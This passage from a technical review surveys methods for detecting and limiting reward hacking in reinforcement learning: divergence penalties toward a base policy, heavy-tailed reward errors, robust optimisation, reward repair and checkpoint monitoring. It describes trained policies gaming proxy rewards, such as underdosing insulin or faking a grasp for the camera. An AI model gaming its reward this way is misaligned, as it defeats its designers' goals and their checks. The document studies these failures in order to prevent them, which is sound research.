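Both methods compare two rewards, so one reward has to be a trusted reference. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and favouring the largest group of rewards that agree, but methods trained on similar data can share a mistake. If success is easy to check, the task version of the reward can serve as the reference. A simulator can compute this reward for inserting a peg into a hole, but there is no formula for how helpful an answer is.

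### An order of work

These checks can be put in order, starting with those that take the least effort. The support for them is uneven.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Write the success criterion, have a second person score some recorded attempts with it, and settle any disagreements | Judgement, prompted by cases such as the ice cup |
| 2. List the failure types to record, and set limits on damage, time and side effects | Judgement |
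| 3. Write the task reward separately from the training reward | Judgement; the experiments show that tuned rewards often fail, but nobody compared experts who kept two versions with experts who didn't |
| 4. Calculate the returns of a completed attempt, an idle one, a harmful one and one that stops just short of the goal, then find the break-even failure rate | Arithmetic, which exposed faults in published rewards; no trial shows how much correcting them improves the trained policy |
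| 5. Solve a small version of the task exactly, including its hardest layout | Experimental support in one grid world |
| 6. If a reference reward exists, measure the distance to it on varied behaviour | Proofs and simulated experiments |
| 7. If the reward is a learned model, score labelled attempts by the starting policy, as Luo and colleagues did | Experimental support in two robot tasks |
| 8. Repeat the relevant checks after changing the algorithm or the discount factor | Experimental support in one grid world |
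| 9. Test the old and new policies blind, from matched starting positions | Evidence for matching positions; judgement for blinding |

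## What limits the damage while training is under way?

A reward that passes every check before training can still fail once the policy behaves in ways that nobody checked. The usual safeguard is to keep the policy close to a base policy that already behaves acceptably, such as one that imitates people. Training maximises the proxy minus a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the base policy. How well this works depends on how the penalty measures distance and how heavily the designer weights it.

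### A proxy that is good near the base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as what happens when optimizing an r-correlated proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy. A proxy reward R̃ is r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward R over the states and actions that the base policy visits.

This definition excludes a reward such as −R, which nobody would call a proxy, even though optimising it would lower the true reward. The definition doesn't limit how far R̃ and R can disagree in situations the base policy never reaches, so average traffic speed qualifies as a proxy.

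Laidlaw and colleagues then prove a lower bound on the change in true reward:

ΔR/σ ≥ (1/r) × [ΔR̃/σ̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

ΔR and ΔR̃ are the changes in average true and proxy reward when the new policy replaces the base policy. Dividing by σ and σ̃, the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy, puts both changes on the same scale. The last term contains the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure μ has moved from the base policy's μ₀:

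χ² = E[μ(s, a)/μ₀(s, a)] − 1

The average is over the new policy's behaviour. If the new policy keeps only half of the base policy's behaviour, measured by probability, and does all of it twice as often, every ratio is 2 and χ² is 1. If it keeps only a hundredth and does all of it a hundred times as often, χ² is 99. If it does anything the base policy never does, χ² is infinite and there is no guarantee.

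The proof expresses the proxy in units of its standard deviation and splits it into r times the true reward plus a remainder with variance 1 − r². Changing the policy can raise the average of the remainder by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward, and dividing this excess by r converts it into units of true reward.

Suppose that χ² = 1 and the proxy has risen by 0.8 standard deviations. At this distance, it could have risen by at most 1 standard deviation.

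| | r = 0.9 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy gain | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Largest gain the remainder could explain | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Guaranteed change in true reward | +0.40 | −0.13 |

With r = 0.9, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.40 standard deviations. With r = 0.5, it may have risen too, but the bound allows a fall of up to 0.13.

To make the bound as high as possible, training maximises the proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ = σ̃√(1 − r²). The bound is zero for the base policy, so a policy that maximises it exactly can't do worse. But it may not do better either. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where some policy improves both rewards, but no policy raises the bound above zero.

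### Similar doses, different patients

The penalties commonly used for language models compare actions, by measuring the KL divergence between the trained and base policies' action probabilities in the same state. In the glucose task, this misses most of the damage. The proxy rewards spending less on insulin, so the trained policy gives slightly less than the base policy would at each step. The penalty for each dose is small, but an episode has 5,760 steps, or 20 days of doses at five-minute intervals. The shortfall accumulates, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the occupancy measure detects this change because it compares glucose levels.

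Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for almost any penalty on action probabilities, however the designer scales it, there is an environment in which a policy improves the penalised score while earning less true reward than the base policy. A chatbot that gives a single answer is an exception, because the whole answer counts as one action and doesn't affect the next prompt. Comparing actions is then equivalent to comparing occupancy measures.

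The choice of divergence also matters. If a policy does something 1,000 times as often as the base policy, each occurrence adds about 7 to the average that makes up the KL divergence, but about 1,000 to the one that makes up χ². The ratio μ/μ₀ is impossible to calculate directly in a large task, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it by training a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart.

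### The results, and how the penalty was set

The table adds two kinds of penalty to the earlier comparison of median true rewards, where higher is better. Each penalty is shown at the strength that worked best.

| Task | No penalty | Base policy | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −57,380 | −2,280 | −1,330 | −1,150 | −930 |
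| Epidemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −599,000 | −72,600 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the traffic and glucose tasks, training with the χ² penalty improved on the base policy about 85 per cent as much as training on the true reward did. In the epidemic task the figure was only 11 per cent, and the best penalty of any kind, KL on states, reached 21 per cent. The best epidemic policies may behave too differently from the base policy for any such penalty to allow them.

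Laidlaw and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini compare the trained chatbot's answers with the base model's. With the χ² penalty, all five runs won 52 to 54 per cent of comparisons. The median was similar with the KL penalty, but one run won only 12 per cent.

However, these results depend on using the true reward, which is supposed to be unavailable, to choose the penalty's strength. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) calls this "infeasible in practice". The choice has large effects. In the traffic task, the χ² penalty on states and actions gave −1,150 at λ = 0.00004 but −54,350 at a quarter of that strength, hardly better than no penalty.

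A designer who doesn't know the correlation r can set λ = σ̃, which is at least as large as the theorem requires for any r. In the full results, this setting gave a median true reward above the base policy's in the traffic task (−1,850) and the tomato task (7.99), and about equal to it in the epidemic task (−12.20). In the glucose task, the median was −113,300, well below the base policy's −72,600. The guarantee applies to an exact optimum with an exact divergence, but training only approximates both.

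The table therefore shows what a penalty can do when a team uses the true metric to tune it. The team can do this by measuring the true metric on a handful of finished policies, which takes far fewer measurements than training on it.

### When a small KL divergence allows a large error

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that a KL penalty can fail even when the divergence is close to zero. They model the proxy as the true reward plus an error, and ask how common very large errors are under the base policy.

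A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, as it does for wealth. Otherwise the tail is light, as it is for height.

Suppose a new policy copies the base policy, except that with probability 10/t it gives an output whose error exceeds t. The base policy's chance of an error above x is 1/x³ in the heavy-tailed case and e⁻ˣ in the light-tailed case.

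| Threshold t | Outputs with an error above t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |

In every row, the average proxy reward rises by about 15 in the heavy-tailed case and 10 in the light-tailed case. With a heavy tail, the policy can get this gain from increasingly rare and large errors, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. In the last row, 99.9 per cent of its outputs are the same as before, so the true reward hardly changes. With a light tail, the KL divergence stays near 10 nats.

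A χ² penalty would block this policy, because χ² rises from about 10,000 in the first row to a million in the last. It too would fail if the error's tail were heavy enough to make its variance infinite.

When tails are light and errors are independent of true quality, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit, provided the true reward has no upper limit. This can fail if the errors depend on quality. For example, a reward model might make errors only on middling answers, those within one standard deviation of average quality. If these errors are large enough, the very highest scores go almost entirely to middling answers, so strict selection yields nothing better. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared light-tailed, and the researchers think dependence of some kind explains why OpenAI's gold scores still fell.

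Researchers scored tens of thousands of texts with two open reward models and searched for texts with extreme scores. The highest-scoring text they found was very improbable under the base policy. A chatbot that produced it 1 per cent of the time would move 13 nats from that policy but raise its average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out larger errors.

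The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training won't necessarily find them. Limiting the reward to a fixed range rules them out, but training on a bounded reward can still produce the wrong behavior. Robometer's probability of success can't exceed 1, yet training on it taught robots to open the wrong drawer. Limits can also distort the goal. A trading agent whose rewards are limited to a fixed range may have no reason to avoid a huge loss more than a moderate one.

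### Training against the worst plausible reward

Instead of trusting one proxy and adding a penalty, Liu and colleagues consider every reward whose correlation with the proxy is r under the base policy. An imaginary opponent picks whichever of these rewards is worst for the current policy, and the policy trains to do as well as possible against it. The opponent's choice has an exact solution. If g is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the worst possible change in true reward is

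r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

With χ² = 1 and g = 0.8, this gives +0.46 at r = 0.9 and −0.12 at r = 0.5. Both are slightly better than the earlier bound, which allowed for combinations of errors that can't occur together.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on the same five tasks. Its policies had higher worst-case returns than policies trained with the χ² penalty, and their true returns were competitive. Their method optimises worst-case return, so the first result is weaker evidence than the second. They chose r by worst-case return, without using the true reward, but acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it yet. If the designer overestimates r, the true reward may lie outside the set, in which case the guarantee no longer applies.

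They also found that the original χ² method trained its second network too little, so some policies still visited situations that the base policy never reached. Training that network more reduced these visits and improved worst-case returns.

A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time and acceleration. The opponent can then change only the weights, and the designer can see from the weights it picks where a policy is most vulnerable. This variant lost some of its advantage when the evaluation included features missing from training.

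### Repairing the reward during training

If the base policy is poor, a strong penalty for moving away from it keeps the new policy poor, while a weak penalty lets the new policy exploit the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* therefore corrects the proxy itself. Each round trains a policy on the current reward, pairs its episodes with episodes from a reference policy, and collects judgments of which episode in each pair is better. A network then learns from these judgments what to add to the original proxy.

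In the peg example, an arm that hovers to the end earns a return of 90 and an arm that seats the peg earns 70, but a person would prefer the second. The correction could raise the second return or lower the first, and the method favours lowering the first. This suits proxies that over-reward bad behaviour. Where the proxy already ranks a pair correctly, the method is designed to leave its rewards unchanged.

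The researchers tested this on the traffic, epidemic, glucose and tomato tasks, with three runs of each. After two rounds of corrections, the method did much better than every alternative except in the traffic task, where it matched a method that learns a reward from scratch. It eventually outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks, and stayed competitive even when that policy was random.

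A computer generated the preferences from the true reward, with some random errors. Real people would have to judge whole episodes, including 20 days of glucose readings, and their mistakes might be more systematic. The repaired reward can also fail under further optimisation. In the glucose task, the policy eventually got worse when the researchers trained it on the repaired reward for longer than they had while making the corrections.

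### Discounting rewards when estimates disagree

Another approach gives less credit for behaviour whose value is uncertain. The uncertainty can be estimated from how much the networks in an ensemble, which are trained separately on the same problem, disagree. Suppose three networks estimate the value of a robot's ordinary grasp at 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82, and of an unusual one at 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3. The unusual grasp has the higher average, 0.9 against 0.8. Subtracting one standard deviation from each average leaves 0.50 for the unusual grasp and 0.78 for the ordinary one, so the robot chooses the ordinary grasp.

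*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) combines disagreement among value networks with disagreement among the annotators who score the behaviour. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6 per cent in grid worlds. The annotators were simulated, and the method assumes that uncertainty is high wherever the reward is badly wrong.

That assumption fails when every judge makes the same mistake. The people who watched a robot hold its gripper in front of the camera could all have agreed that it had grasped the object. Networks trained on their verdicts would then have given similar scores, so the discount would have been small. In Liu and colleagues' chatbot test, an ensemble of reward models improved only a little on the base policy and had a lower worst-case return than their own method.

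### Measuring the true metric during training

These methods, detectors of unusual actions, and Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule can all fail when their assumptions do not hold, so a team still needs to measure the true metric at intervals. *Repairing Reward Functions* reports that the methods it compared often swung between good and bad policies from one round to the next, which made them "impractical without ground-truth evaluation".

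No experiment here establishes the best interval between checks, but the OpenAI curves suggest spacing them by how far the policy has moved rather than by hours of training. In the earlier example, the gold score peaked at 20 nats. A team that checked at 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 nats would record gains of 1.45, 1.68, 1.78, 1.78 and 1.70, and could keep a checkpoint close to the peak. With checks only at 4 and 100 nats, the team would miss the peak and record gains of 1.45 and 0.79.

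Frequent checks on a real robot have to be small. Suppose the base policy succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and each check consists of 30 trials, with an alarm at 19 or fewer successes. If the success rate falls to 60 per cent, a single check has a 71 per cent chance of raising the alarm. If it falls to 70 per cent, that chance is only 27 per cent, but three checks have a 61 per cent chance of raising at least one alarm. If the success rate doesn't fall, ten checks still have a 23 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. An alarm should therefore pause training for a larger test rather than end the run.

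The earlier advice on success criteria, failure types and side-by-side comparison applies to these checks too, with the base policy as the comparison.

A held-out metric is one that training doesn't use. If the team uses that metric to choose a checkpoint, the metric overstates the chosen checkpoint's success, and the error grows as the team compares more checkpoints. For example, if every checkpoint has a true success rate of 70 per cent and the team gives each one 50 trials, the highest-scoring checkpoint will probably score above 70 per cent by chance.

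| Checkpoints compared | Typical best measured success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 5 | 78% |
| 20 | 82% |
| 100 | 86% |

Repeating the winner's trials would correct for this luck. It would not expose a policy that happens to suit those 50 starting positions, because that policy would do well on them again. The same problem builds up when the team adjusts the reward or penalty after each check, because the team is then optimising the held-out metric by hand, even though the training algorithm never uses it.

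The team can replace some of the regular test conditions as training continues, and keep a separate final audit like the one in *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies*. If the team changes the training because a policy failed the audit, the audit conditions have influenced the next policy, so the next audit needs new ones.
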